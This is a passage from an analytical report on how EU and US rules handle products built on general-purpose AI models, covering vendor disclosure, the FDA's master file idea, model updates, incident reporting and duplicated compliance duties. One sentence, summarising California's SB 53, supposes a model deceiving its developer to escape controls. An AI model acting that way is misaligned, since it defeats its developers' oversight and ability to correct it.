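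Product makers will have to tell their own customers more than the model provider tells them. When the Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, the makers of the loan product and the CV ranking will have to give the bank and the employer instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The provider's form contains none of this, so the makers will have to produce most of it by testing. The Act will also require the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. That agreement could fill the gaps in the form if the maker has enough bargaining power to get useful terms.

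*EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported that the AI Office could enforce the rules on new models from August 2026 and on existing models from August 2027. A firm that builds on a model released before August 2025 may therefore still lack the documents that should come with a newer one.

### What contracts can get from a vendor

US bank regulators address the same problem from the buyer's side. Their joint guidance on third-party relationships, issued in June 2023, covers planning, choosing a vendor, negotiating the contract, monitoring the vendor and ending the relationship. A bank remains just as responsible for an activity when it hires a vendor to perform it. The regulators ask banks to take more care where a failure would seriously affect customers, as it could with loan decisions.

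Before choosing the loan product, the bank would look into the vendor's finances, experience, security and use of subcontractors. In the contract it might seek the right to audit, limits on what the vendor can do with its data, prompt notice of security incidents and a say over subcontractors. These terms directly address the fifth row of the table, which the EU form barely covers.

They also extend only to the product maker, because the bank's contract is with the product maker and not with the provider that supplies it. The bank can insist that the product maker obtain certain promises from the provider, but a small product maker may be unable to get them. Large providers commonly promise not to train on business customers' data by default, and they supply outside auditors' reports on their security. A promise to report every weakness they find in a model's reading of long documents would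 be much less common.

The guidance recognises that providers may refuse to share information. It says a bank that cannot get what it wants should document what is missing, understand the risk this creates and look for alternatives, such as other sources of information, extra controls or another vendor. For the loan product, counting the pages that reach the model would be a good extra control, because it would cost much less than a lawsuit over disclosure and would work even if the provider had never noticed the fault.

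Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers a summary of the training data, the system's known limitations, and how they had tested it for performance and discrimination. The act that replaced it also calls for developers to document their tools for deployers. For the CV ranking, the obvious developer is the product maker, which can pass on only what it knows. If the provider never mentioned skipped pages and the product maker's own tests missed them, an honest list of known limitations would leave them out. A duty to disclose known limitations also gives a firm some reason not to look for others, unless another rule makes it test.

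### How much providers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known measurement of what providers make public ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model). Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it since 2023. They score companies out of 100 on whether they disclose specific facts about a model's data, training, capabilities, risks and use. Rishi Bommasani, who leads work on the index, was vice-chair of the group that wrote the transparency chapter of the European Commission's code.

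*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave companies an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power used in training, how people used the models, and the effects of that use.

The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored some companies for the first time, so the two averages measure somewhat different things, and the fall from 58 to 40 doesn't mean that companies withdrew a third of what they used to publish. The gap between IBM and the lowest scorers is more informative, because it suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. This weakens the argument that secrecy is commercially necessary. IBM may have less to lose from disclosure, though, because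 it sells mainly to other businesses and does not compete at the frontier as OpenAI or Google do.

A high score would not guarantee that the bank learns about skipped pages. The index covers public disclosure, and a large customer may learn more in private. It also credits disclosure on topics that hardly affect a loan, such as energy use. A provider could score well for describing risks by publishing long reports on whether its model helps with biological weapons, and still have nothing to tell the maker of a loan product. The index is good evidence that product makers can't count on public documents, but much weaker evidence about which providers are safest to buy from.

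### The FDA's proposed master file

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices suggested a voluntary "foundation model device master file", which would let providers give the regulator information they won't give their customers. The paper directly addressed devices built on other companies' models. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices had not, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. Innolitics reports that FDA staff had suggested using the existing master file programme for such a model in the 2024 minutes of a meeting about one product.

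The idea borrows from an arrangement for suppliers of ordinary materials. Brigid Bondoc of Morrison Foerster gave MedTech Dive the example of a company that makes gel capsules. The capsule maker may not want to show a drug company its ingredients or manufacturing process, but the FDA needs to know them to assess a drug that comes in the capsule, so the capsule maker can give the details to the agency in confidence.

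For the hospital's chatbot, the process would have four steps:

1. The provider sends the FDA a confidential file about its model. The file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, supported uses, known limitations and failures, results on health benchmarks and for different groups of patients, safeguards, and commitments about updates.
2. When the health company applies to sell its chatbot, it refers to the file. It needs the provider's permission to do so, but does not have to see the contents.
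3. The FDA's reviewers read the file alongside the application. If it reports that the model skips pages in scanned documents, they can ask the health company for tests on scanned medical records.
4. The health company proves that its own chatbot is safe and effective. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) stresses that submitting a file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

Without the last step, a health company could advertise that its chatbot ran on an "FDA-reviewed model", and hospitals might mistake this for evidence about the chatbot.

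The main attraction is that reviewers could ask the health company the right questions even if the company never saw the information behind them. A reviewer who knew where the model failed could request 100 well-chosen test records instead of accepting 100 random ones. Wilson Sonsini adds that the FDA could rely on one consistent body of information about a model, without asking each device maker for facts the maker may not have. If twenty companies built chatbots on the same model, the reviewers would learn of a common fault once and could look for it in all twenty applications, which no single device maker could do.

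The proposal also suits genuine trade secrets. Reviewers could learn, for example, whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data without the provider revealing that data to competitors. In this respect the FDA's proposal resembles the boxes that the EU form reserves for authorities, but it also covers known failures, which the form omits.

Its greatest weakness is that nobody has to take part. The FDA acknowledges, as quoted by Innolitics, that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A capsule maker depends on drug companies for its income, but most large model providers earn their money elsewhere, so a few medical products may not justify the work of preparing a file and keeping it current. A provider's lawyers might also dislike a document that records which failures the company knew about and when, since an injured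 patient could later try to obtain it.

Innolitics is more hopeful and suggests that providers could use such disclosures to attract medical customers. That could happen if the FDA reviewed applications faster when the underlying model had a file, and device makers came to prefer those models as a result. But the FDA hasn't offered faster review, and providers have little reason to compete for customers who can't yet sell their products. The first providers to file will probably be those with their own health businesses.

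A file could also become outdated, because the provider may release a new version of the model before the FDA has finished reviewing the chatbot. The provider could commit in the file to giving notice of updates, but a provider that files voluntarily might be slow to revise it. The health company would have difficulty noticing, because it cannot read the file. At a minimum, each file should identify the exact versions it covers, and an application should be able to refer only to the version used in the product.

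Even when the master file is up to date, its secrecy can leave faults unfixed. The FDA's reviewers would know about the skipped pages, but the health company's engineers would have to infer the fault from the tests the reviewers requested. They might then repair the chatbot for scanned medical records and miss the same fault in a long conversation with a patient. Telling the health company directly would help patients more than telling only the FDA. The master file makes most sense for information the provider has a good reason to hide, and providers usually have no good reason to hide known failures.

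The FDA's idea would be hard to copy for the other two products. Bank examiners could perhaps read a similar file, but they review how a bank uses a product and don't approve the product for sale. No US agency would be in place to read a file on the CV ranking, because none reviews hiring tools before employers use them.

### Open-weight models

All these arrangements assume that the provider is still around and has some relationship with the product maker. That may not hold when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own computers, perhaps years later, without signing a contract or telling the company.

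Two of the bank's needs then become easier to meet. If the loan product runs on the bank's own machines, the loan files can stay there, so the bank does not need a provider's promises about its data. The model also stays the same until the bank or the product maker replaces it. When the borrower complains in June, the bank can load the exact model that read his file in March and run it again with the same settings. Other people can also test the same weights, and if they publish a fault, every user can learn of it without the original developer's cooperation.

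Finding out about unpublished failures is harder with free, open-source models, because there may be nobody to ask. The EU's duty to inform product makers doesn't cover these models unless they pose systemic risk. A product maker that fine-tunes one lightly doesn't become the provider of a new model, because the threshold for that, which CMS's *General-purpose AI models* discusses, is high. So no company owes anyone the documents that Article 53 would otherwise require. The product maker still has its duties for the finished product, and must meet them with whatever the developer chose to publish.

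A hosting company that runs the open model on its own servers for a fee can give the bank the contract it otherwise lacks, with promises to protect its data, keep a version available and answer support calls. But the company did not train the model, so it cannot tell the bank which languages the training data covered or whether a benchmark leaked into it. According to Covington, the FDA would also let platform providers submit master files. A hosting company's file could usefully describe how the company runs the model and controls versions, but would probably repeat the developer's public claims about training.

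Open weights do not necessarily mean poor documentation. IBM, which had the highest score in the transparency index, publishes the weights of its Granite models. A product maker might reasonably prefer a well-documented open model to a stronger closed one whose provider won't discuss its failures, especially for a task as narrow as extracting figures from a loan file. But it should budget for providing its own support. If the open model skips pages, the product maker can fine-tune it, split the documents or replace the model, but it cannot rely on the developer to release a fix.

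## Model updates, monitoring and incident reports

When a developer fixes a model, the new version may get things wrong that the old version got right. Suppose the health company tests its chest-pain chatbot in January, and the FDA authorises the chatbot based on those tests. In June the model's provider releases a new version, and in December it switches the old one off. From then on, the January tests apply only to a version that patients can no longer use. The new version may well give better advice about chest pain, but the company won't know until it tests again.

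### How much answers change between versions

A product may get worse when its maker switches to a newer model, even though new versions usually score higher on average. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested the effect of changing models on a narrow task, grading from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query. They changed only the model and kept the instructions the same. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini on one set of queries, the share of grades that matched those of human judges fell from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions but rose from 39% to 45% under another. Instructions that a product maker wrote for the old model may therefore suit the new one badly.

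A better average can also hide new errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but Yu and colleagues found that it failed 5.7% of the cases the older version had got right. Suppose the chatbot gives the right advice in 900 of 1,000 test cases with the old model and in 930 with the new one. The new model could have corrected 80 errors and introduced 50. If those 50 include patients with a past heart operation, the upgrade has made the chatbot more dangerous for them. The company therefore needs to check which answers changed as well as the total number correct.

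Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found the same pattern in small open-weight models. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly picked the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 picked the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu looked for a measurement that could flag such cases while the model was answering, so that software could send the risky ones back to the old version. The best measurement varied with the task and the update. Their method also requires keeping the old version running, and it uses internal calculations that a company renting a closed model cannot see.

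There is less medical evidence, and it is older. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared chatbots' answers to 12 thyroid scenarios between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini's answer changed in seven scenarios, Copilot's in five and ChatGPT's in four. Some of the new answers followed clinical guidelines more closely and others less closely. Chatbots can answer the same question differently on the same day, so updates may not explain every change.

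Published results are hard to reuse if they don't identify the model version. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, raises this objection to a review of language models in mental health care. The review covered studies of "GPT-4", a name OpenAI had used for several versions that behaved differently.

### Fixed versions and retirement dates

A product maker can usually avoid surprise upgrades by requesting a dated version of a model instead of an alias, a general name that the provider redirects to newer versions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that all nine providers it compared offered versioned names, but only two published a list of which version each alias pointed to. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in 19 months.

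Even if a customer requests a fixed version of a model, the provider can still change the filters or hidden instructions around it, and either change could alter the chatbot's advice. Using only public information, Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let outsiders confirm that the model answering requests was the one in its published safety tests.

Even a model with published weights can change if another company hosts it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. There was no way to confirm the changes, and two hosting companies would not share details when contacted.

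The provider eventually withdraws the fixed version too. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) describes the notice that three large providers promise.

| Provider | Notice before a model's retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models |
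| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date for generally available models, at least two weeks' notice for previews |

Kim also searched GitHub for software that had moved off a retired model. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. The figure was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Fewer than 5% of the developers' notes mentioned a test suite. One program mishandled the error from a retired model and identified every dog as a golden retriever. A medical chatbot with the same fault could give every patient the same reassuring advice.

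Some of these programs were no longer in active use, and Kim's search terms included an error message, which makes repairs easier to find than planned upgrades. A medical device maker should do much better, but even a careful one could find 60 days too short. With 1,000 conversations a month, the health company would need about three months to see the 60 or so emergencies that a live test of its chatbot requires. Using a hosting company can give a maker more time. Abraham and Bucknall report that Amazon's cloud service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it.

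### The FDA's change control plans

A US medical device maker must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that improves every few months, this could mean frequent applications. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for specific future changes as part of an application to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) gives the details.

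Suppose a company sells a program that finds fractures in X-rays, and it expects to retrain the program for a new brand of X-ray machine. Its plan would have three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the change and the performance the company expects afterwards. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test.
2. The modification protocol covers how the company will collect new images, retrain the program, test it against pass marks set in advance, and tell users about the update. The tests compare the new version with both the original and the most recent one.
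3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

If the retrained program passes, the company can release it without another application. If it fails and the company cannot fix the problem, the company records the failure and keeps the existing version. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell.

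All this assumes that the maker controls the changes. The health company cannot list the changes to its chatbot's model, because it doesn't know what the provider will do next. It also cannot describe the new training data or the retraining, because it will see neither. The problem is most serious when a new model fails the tests. The fracture company can keep its old program, but the health company can keep the old model only until the provider retires it. After that, it must withdraw the chatbot or find another model, which may also need the FDA's permission.

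The company could avoid part of this problem by listing the change as "replace this version with its successor" and promising to rerun all the original tests first. It could also name a second provider's model as a reserve and test it in advance. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept such a general plan. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests that plans may help with some changes to generative devices, but Hall Render notes that such changes are hard to specify fully in advance. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering a range of requirements, from having the maker document a change in its own quality system to requiring FDA authorisation beforehand.

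### Monitoring the chatbot and the model underneath

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) also summarises three kinds of monitoring that the discussion paper describes for devices already on sale. The maker could periodically rerun its pre-sale tests. Clinicians could review a sample of real conversations. The maker could also watch for declining performance caused by changes in the patients, the data or the underlying model.

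These methods catch different failures. Rerunning the tests is the best way to notice that the provider has changed the model, because nothing else in the tests changes. It would not reveal that the hospital had started scanning its records in a new format, but a clinician reading real conversations might notice that the chatbot kept missing operations listed in those records. None of the three methods necessarily shows whether a patient followed the advice, which the hospital is better placed to find out.

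The FDA has also asked how makers should detect updates to another company's model, and Covington mentions that they could use contracts and technical controls. A contract could require notice of any change, including changes to filters. Innolitics proposed a technical control to the FDA in 2024, which was that makers rerun their tests every night. The health company could, for example, run 200 newly generated records through its chatbot each night and set off an alarm if the chatbot skips a page in three or more. If the chatbot usually skips a page in one record in 500, a false alarm would occur about once in four months. If an update raised that rate to one in 50, the alarm would go off on the first night about three times in four. If the rate only doubled, the alarm would take about three weeks on average, and some patients could get bad advice in the meantime.

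That delay matters for the FDA's most contentious suggestion, which is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version and one group of patients, and that the cost of the study can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. This is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for reducing testing before sale, because monitoring detects a fatal error only after patients have been exposed to it.

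The FDA may not make the trade. Lenz says it has been reluctant to do so before, even though its guidance allows it. She also points out that existing quality rules require new tests when the maker changes the design, but a generative device's performance can drift without a design change. The FDA may need to update those rules.

The paper gives makers the main responsibility for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and insurers, according to MedTech Dive. It proposes no duty for the model's provider.

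### When a bank validates again

Banks have much more discretion. Under the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, the timing of validation depends partly on how often and how much a model changes. The guidance sets no interval and doesn't define how big a change must be to require fresh validation. Under its predecessor, SR 11-7, banks were expected to review every model at least once a year and validate material changes. SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, so the bank has to write its own rule for the loan product.

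A sensible rule would require more testing for larger changes. The bank might rerun a few hundred test files after the provider adjusted a filter, but it would repeat the full validation after a change of model version. If the provider retired the old model before validation was complete, the bank could use the new one with restrictions, such as having an officer read every file in full. SR 26-2 allows this kind of temporary use for the models it does cover.

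This flexibility suits forced model retirements better than the FDA's plans do. The bank can be this flexible because staff can process loans by hand and reverse a wrong refusal. The weakness is that the bank decides which changes are important and bears the cost when it decides that one is. An examiner may disagree, but probably only months later.

### One death and seven reporting duties

Suppose the chatbot starts skipping pages after an update, and the woman with chest pain dies as a result. Her family finds the conversation on her phone and shows it to the hospital. Which firms must report the incident depends on where she lived and which law applies.

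| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Harm threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules for hospitals | The hospital | The FDA and the maker for a death, normally the maker alone for an injury | The device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury | 10 working days |
| US device rules for makers | The health company | The FDA | The same, or a malfunction likely to cause such harm if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
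| EU device law | The health company | The national device authority | The device led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health, or to a serious public health threat | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's maker | The national market surveillance authority | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach |
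| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's provider | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code of practice | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, and 10 for a death |
| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
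| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A large frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Close to California's | 72 hours |

In the US, the health company would have to report the death to the FDA. The hospital probably would too, though it might argue that a visitor to its website was not yet its patient. Neither has to tell the model's provider, and the provider has no duty to report to the FDA because it sells a general-purpose model, not a medical device. If the woman had asked a general chatbot instead, these device rules would not apply.

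In the EU, the health company would report the death under medical device law within 10 days. If the chatbot also counts as a high-risk system, the company does not have to report the death again under the AI Act, which for medical devices requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights law. The model's provider has a separate duty to report if the model poses systemic risk, and under the code of practice it should do so within 10 days of learning that the model was involved. Under the code, providers should also look for incidents in sources such as news reports, and give other firms and users a way to report them.

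The state laws were written for a different kind of danger. SB 53 covers deaths or injuries that result from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or from losing control of the model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, so sixty deaths from skipped pages at sixty hospitals would not qualify.

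### Fifty hospitals that each notice one more error

Most of the chatbot's errors will not kill anyone. Suppose 50 hospitals use chatbots built on the same model, and doctors at each hospital notice an average of one skipped page a month, always in time to prevent harm. After an update, the average doubles to two. A hospital would see two or more in about a quarter of months even without the update, so it has no reason to be alarmed. If 25 companies each supply chatbots to two of the hospitals, each company would hear of about four errors a month instead of two, but it would hear of four or more by chance in about one month in seven. Across all 50 hospitals, the monthly total would rise from about 50 to 100, which would almost never happen by chance.

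Only the provider supplies all 25 companies, so it is best placed to connect the errors, but it may never hear about them. US hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. The companies must report a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but only once they know of it. Even if all 25 companies reported to the FDA, their reports would identify the chatbots but not necessarily the model inside them, so the agency could easily treat the errors as 25 unrelated problems.

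The borrower and the job applicant have even less coverage. No US rule in the table applies to a wrongly refused loan or an unread CV. In the EU, from December 2027, a ranking product's breach of discrimination law could count as a serious incident that its maker would have to report, but someone would first have to compare how often applicants from each group got past the ranking.

Other events produce more than one report. The FDA could hear about the woman's death from the hospital and the health company. In the EU, the health company could report it to a device authority while the model's provider reported it to the AI Office, and neither company's report would have to include what the other knows. A theft of model weights that led to someone's death could require a report to California within 15 days and another to New York within 72 hours.

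### Objections to wider reporting

If regulators required reports of smaller errors to fill this gap, they could receive more than they can review. The FDA already receives more than two million device reports a year. If a model processes 10 million long documents a day and skips a page in one out of 500, its provider would have 20,000 errors to report daily, nearly all of them harmless. Such a broad duty would also put firms that look for errors at a disadvantage, because they would have more to report than firms that don't.

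Confidentiality is a harder problem because the most useful evidence of the chatbot's mistake is the woman's conversation and her medical file. US health privacy law lets a hospital share patient information with the maker of an FDA-regulated product for safety purposes, but that permission does not obviously extend to the company that supplied the model. Firms also worry that a report will help someone sue them. Under the FDA's rules, a report is not an admission of fault, and California exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law. That exemption may make developers more candid, but it may also prevent a hospital using the same model from learning of the incident.

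These objections apply much less to simple counts. Each health company could send the provider a monthly total of skipped pages, broken down by model version and document type. The totals would contain no patient's words and take little time to prepare, but the provider could still see from them the rise from 50 to 100.

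## Where general and sector rules require the same work twice

A health company that counts its chatbot's skipped pages for the model's provider may need the same count for several regulators. In the EU, the chatbot can fall under both medical device law and the AI Act, and a bank's loan product under both banking law and the Act. Companies complain that they have to do the same work twice, but people use "duplication" for three different situations, only two of which are wasteful.

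### Repeated tests, repeated paperwork and tests that only look alike

Suppose the health company tests its chatbot on the records of 1,000 patients with real emergencies. The chatbot recognises 950 of the emergencies, and a device reviewer accepts the result. If an AI regulator then refused to look at that result and required the same test again, the company would have to pay for a second test and would learn almost nothing new from it.

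If the AI regulator accepted the result but wanted it in a different format, the company would only have to write it up twice. That wastes less effort, but it can also cause mistakes, because an engineer who corrects the error rate in one file may forget to correct it in the other.

Other tests look alike but protect different interests. Suppose the device reviewer requires the chatbot to recognise at least 95% of emergencies, and it recognises 950 out of 1,000. An official concerned with discrimination would want to know whether it serves some patients worse than others. If 100 of the records are translations, the chatbot might have recognised 873 of the 900 emergencies in the original records (97%) but only 77 of the 100 in the translations. The company can use the same test results for both reviews if it noted which records were translations, but it has to calculate the rate for each group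 as well as the overall rate. A regulator who dropped the group calculation as a duplicate would hide the chatbot's worse performance on translations.

Even an exact repeat can be worth paying for if someone independent does it, as when a bank's validators rerun the developers' tests.

### What a device maker can reuse

An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk under the AI Act if device law requires an outside body to assess the device. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this covers the vast majority of AI medical devices. It would cover the chest-pain chatbot, which would be in class IIa or higher.

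The Medical Device Coordination Group, on which the member states sit, and the AI Board jointly wrote the official guidance of June 2025 on how the two laws fit together (MDCG, 2025). The guidance isn't binding, and lawmakers have since changed some of the dates, but it compares the two laws duty by duty.

| Duty | What device law already requires | What the AI Act adds | What the maker can reuse |
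|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process for finding and reducing risks over the product's life | Risks to fundamental rights and from biased data | The process and the risk file |
| Data | Sound clinical data that represents the intended patients | Rules for training, validation and test data, including a search for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination | Data sets that suit both purposes |
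| Documentation | A description of the software, its design and its risk controls | Details of data governance, key design choices and the computing resources used | One set of documents for both laws |
| Quality system | Written procedures that cover the whole device | Procedures for data governance, record-keeping and human oversight of the AI | The existing system, with additions |
| Traceability | A record of each device's path through the supply chain | Automatic logs of what the system did | Very little |
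| Outside assessment | An audit of the quality system and a review of documents | A check against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems | The same procedure |
| Monitoring after sale | A plan for collecting and acting on safety data | Where relevant, a watch on how the system interacts with other AI systems | The existing plan, if it protects people equally well |

Most of the overlap is procedural. The health company needs only one risk file, one set of documents and one assessment, and MDCG strongly encourages makers to combine the work. A company that runs two separate systems creates some of the duplication itself, perhaps because its lawyers think separate files are safer.

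The additions are mostly new work, but less so than the table suggests. MDCG's description of the clinical data required by device law mentions patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity, among other characteristics. A chatbot that missed heart attacks in one ethnic group would therefore be a safety problem under device law, whether or not anyone called it discrimination. In medicine, unequal treatment often harms health, and device reviewers already look for such harm.

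Medical device reviewers may overlook unequal treatment that injures nobody. Suppose a medical chatbot often refuses to answer people who write in broken French and tells them to phone the hospital. They all get the right care, but only after an hour on hold. A device reviewer could reasonably accept this as a safe way to handle unclear messages, while an official applying discrimination law might object.

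The AI Act can't replace medical device law. It requires makers to test accuracy and robustness against measures they set in advance, but it doesn't explicitly require a clinical evaluation. A company could meet every AI Act duty and still have no evidence that patients benefit from its medical chatbot.

The combined rules also leave a gap. A hospital that builds a device only for its own patients, under device law's conditions for in-house devices, needs no outside assessment, so MDCG concludes that the device is not high-risk. Yet an in-house chatbot could give the same fatal advice as a commercial one. MDCG has promised more guidance on in-house devices.

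### Devices stayed in and machinery moved out

In July 2026, after eight months of negotiation, the EU changed how the AI Act treats these overlaps. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

Much of the argument concerned an annex to the Act that lists product laws in two sections. Makers of products in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, must follow the Act's high-risk duties as well as the product law. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. Officials instead write similar requirements into the product laws, so that a maker has one main law to follow.

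The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would have kept devices in Section A and delayed the duties that apply to them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a history of the changes by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Parliament wanted to move every product law in Section A to Section B. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted device makers to keep following both laws. Negotiators failed to agree on April 28, 2026, but reached a deal on May 6 that moved machinery to Section B and left devices in Section A.

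Machinery makers will still have to meet the substance of the AI Act. The Commission must add the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to machinery law, including those on quality systems, monitoring and incident reports, and the added requirements must apply by August 2, 2028. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, makers can rely on standards written for the Act. They will therefore still do most of the same tests, but under one law.

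The regulation justifies the move by citing possible overlaps and "the specific nature of machinery". Medical device law also overlaps with the Act, so the first reason doesn't explain the different treatment. Politics may explain more. MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, credits sustained pressure from Germany. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety standards, notes that the machinery amendment arrived at short notice and long remained contentious. But there is also a reasonable argument for the distinction. When the AI in a factory press fails, it mainly threatens workers' hands, which machinery law was written to protect. A medical chatbot makes judgments about people that can be unfair as well as unsafe.

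### The new dates

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses, including the loan product and the CV ranking, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in medical devices and other products in Section A from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies.

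The Commission had wanted the duties to start only once it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, with a final deadline in case they weren't. Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates make planning easier, but the duties will start even if the standards aren't ready.

The chest-pain chatbot may fall into both groups, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage. Under the Omnibus, such a product needs the assessment in device law, but the Omnibus doesn't expressly settle which date applies, so a cautious company would prepare for the earlier one.

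A product already on the market before its date is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. This helps makers of conventional devices, who can keep selling the same device for years. It may help the health company much less, because replacing a retired language model could well count as a significant change.

Device makers could also face delays if too few outside assessors qualify under the AI Act, and the wait could take longer than the duplicate paperwork. Bodies that already assess devices may check the Act's requirements too if officials have confirmed their expertise, but they must apply for designation under the Act by January 28, 2028. The Omnibus lets them make a single application under both laws where device law provides for one.

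### A power to remove duplicates

The Omnibus also lets the Commission remove overlaps one at a time. It can limit a specific AI Act duty for a product in Section A if the product law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission must adopt the first of these limits by August 2, 2027. It must also publish guidelines by August 1, 2027, on how makers can combine their work under the two laws.

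This is the right test because it compares the protection people get rather than the wording of the two laws. It also allows partial limits. For example, the Commission could decide that device law already ensures a chatbot's test data represents its patients, and waive that part of the data duty while keeping the requirement to check for discrimination.

But the Commission will have to make many such judgments in a short time, and Parliament or the Council can block any of them. Until the limits take effect, makers have to plan to comply fully with both laws. The power also doesn't cover the loan product or the CV ranking, because it applies only to AI that is high-risk as part of a regulated product.

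### The industry's case and the lawmakers' answer

MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that medical device law already sets rigorous requirements for safety and performance, so adding the AI Act makes compliance more complex and could delay patients' access to new technology without helping to "raise the bar". The association wanted makers to meet AI requirements through device law alone. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, adds that 95% of Europe's device companies are small or growing firms and that makers no longer choose to launch devices first in the EU.

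In the regulation's preamble, the lawmakers describe the Act as covering risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency. They therefore see it as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them". MDCG had taken a similar position a year earlier, arguing that device law doesn't explicitly address risks specific to AI.

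Both the industry and the lawmakers overstate their case. If device law already covered everything in the Act, a maker could comply largely by citing its existing documents, at modest extra cost. The cost is high only if much of the work is new, in which case the Act does require more than device law. But the lawmakers can't be right that there is no duplication, since the same regulation gives the Commission the power to remove it. I find the lawmakers more convincing on what makers should test, and the industry more convincing on how many laws makers should have to consult.

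The most prominent cost estimate comes from DIGITALEUROPE, which says that moving machinery to Section B will save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. It credits the figure to a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, published by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, but gives no calculation. The figure is also a maximum, so it doesn't establish what a typical manufacturer would save.

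The important figure is the share of such a sum spent on duplicate work. Suppose a small company did spend €600,000 on the AI Act in a year, with €100,000 going to repeated tests, €200,000 to a second set of documents and €300,000 to bias tests it had never done before. Only the first two items, half the total, are waste. The company could avoid most of the €200,000 under the existing rules by keeping one set of documents. Moving its product to Section B wouldn't save the €300,000 if officials then wrote the same bias tests into the product law.

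DIGITALEUROPE also cites a projection that the Act would cut investment in AI by nearly 20%. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published the projection in July 2021, almost three years before the EU adopted the final text, so it is weak evidence about the current law. It also doesn't measure the overlap with device law.

The device industry may still get the change it wants. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. MedTech Europe (2026) described the revision as ongoing in June. If it passes before August 2028, device makers may never have to follow both laws at once.

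### The shortcut for banks

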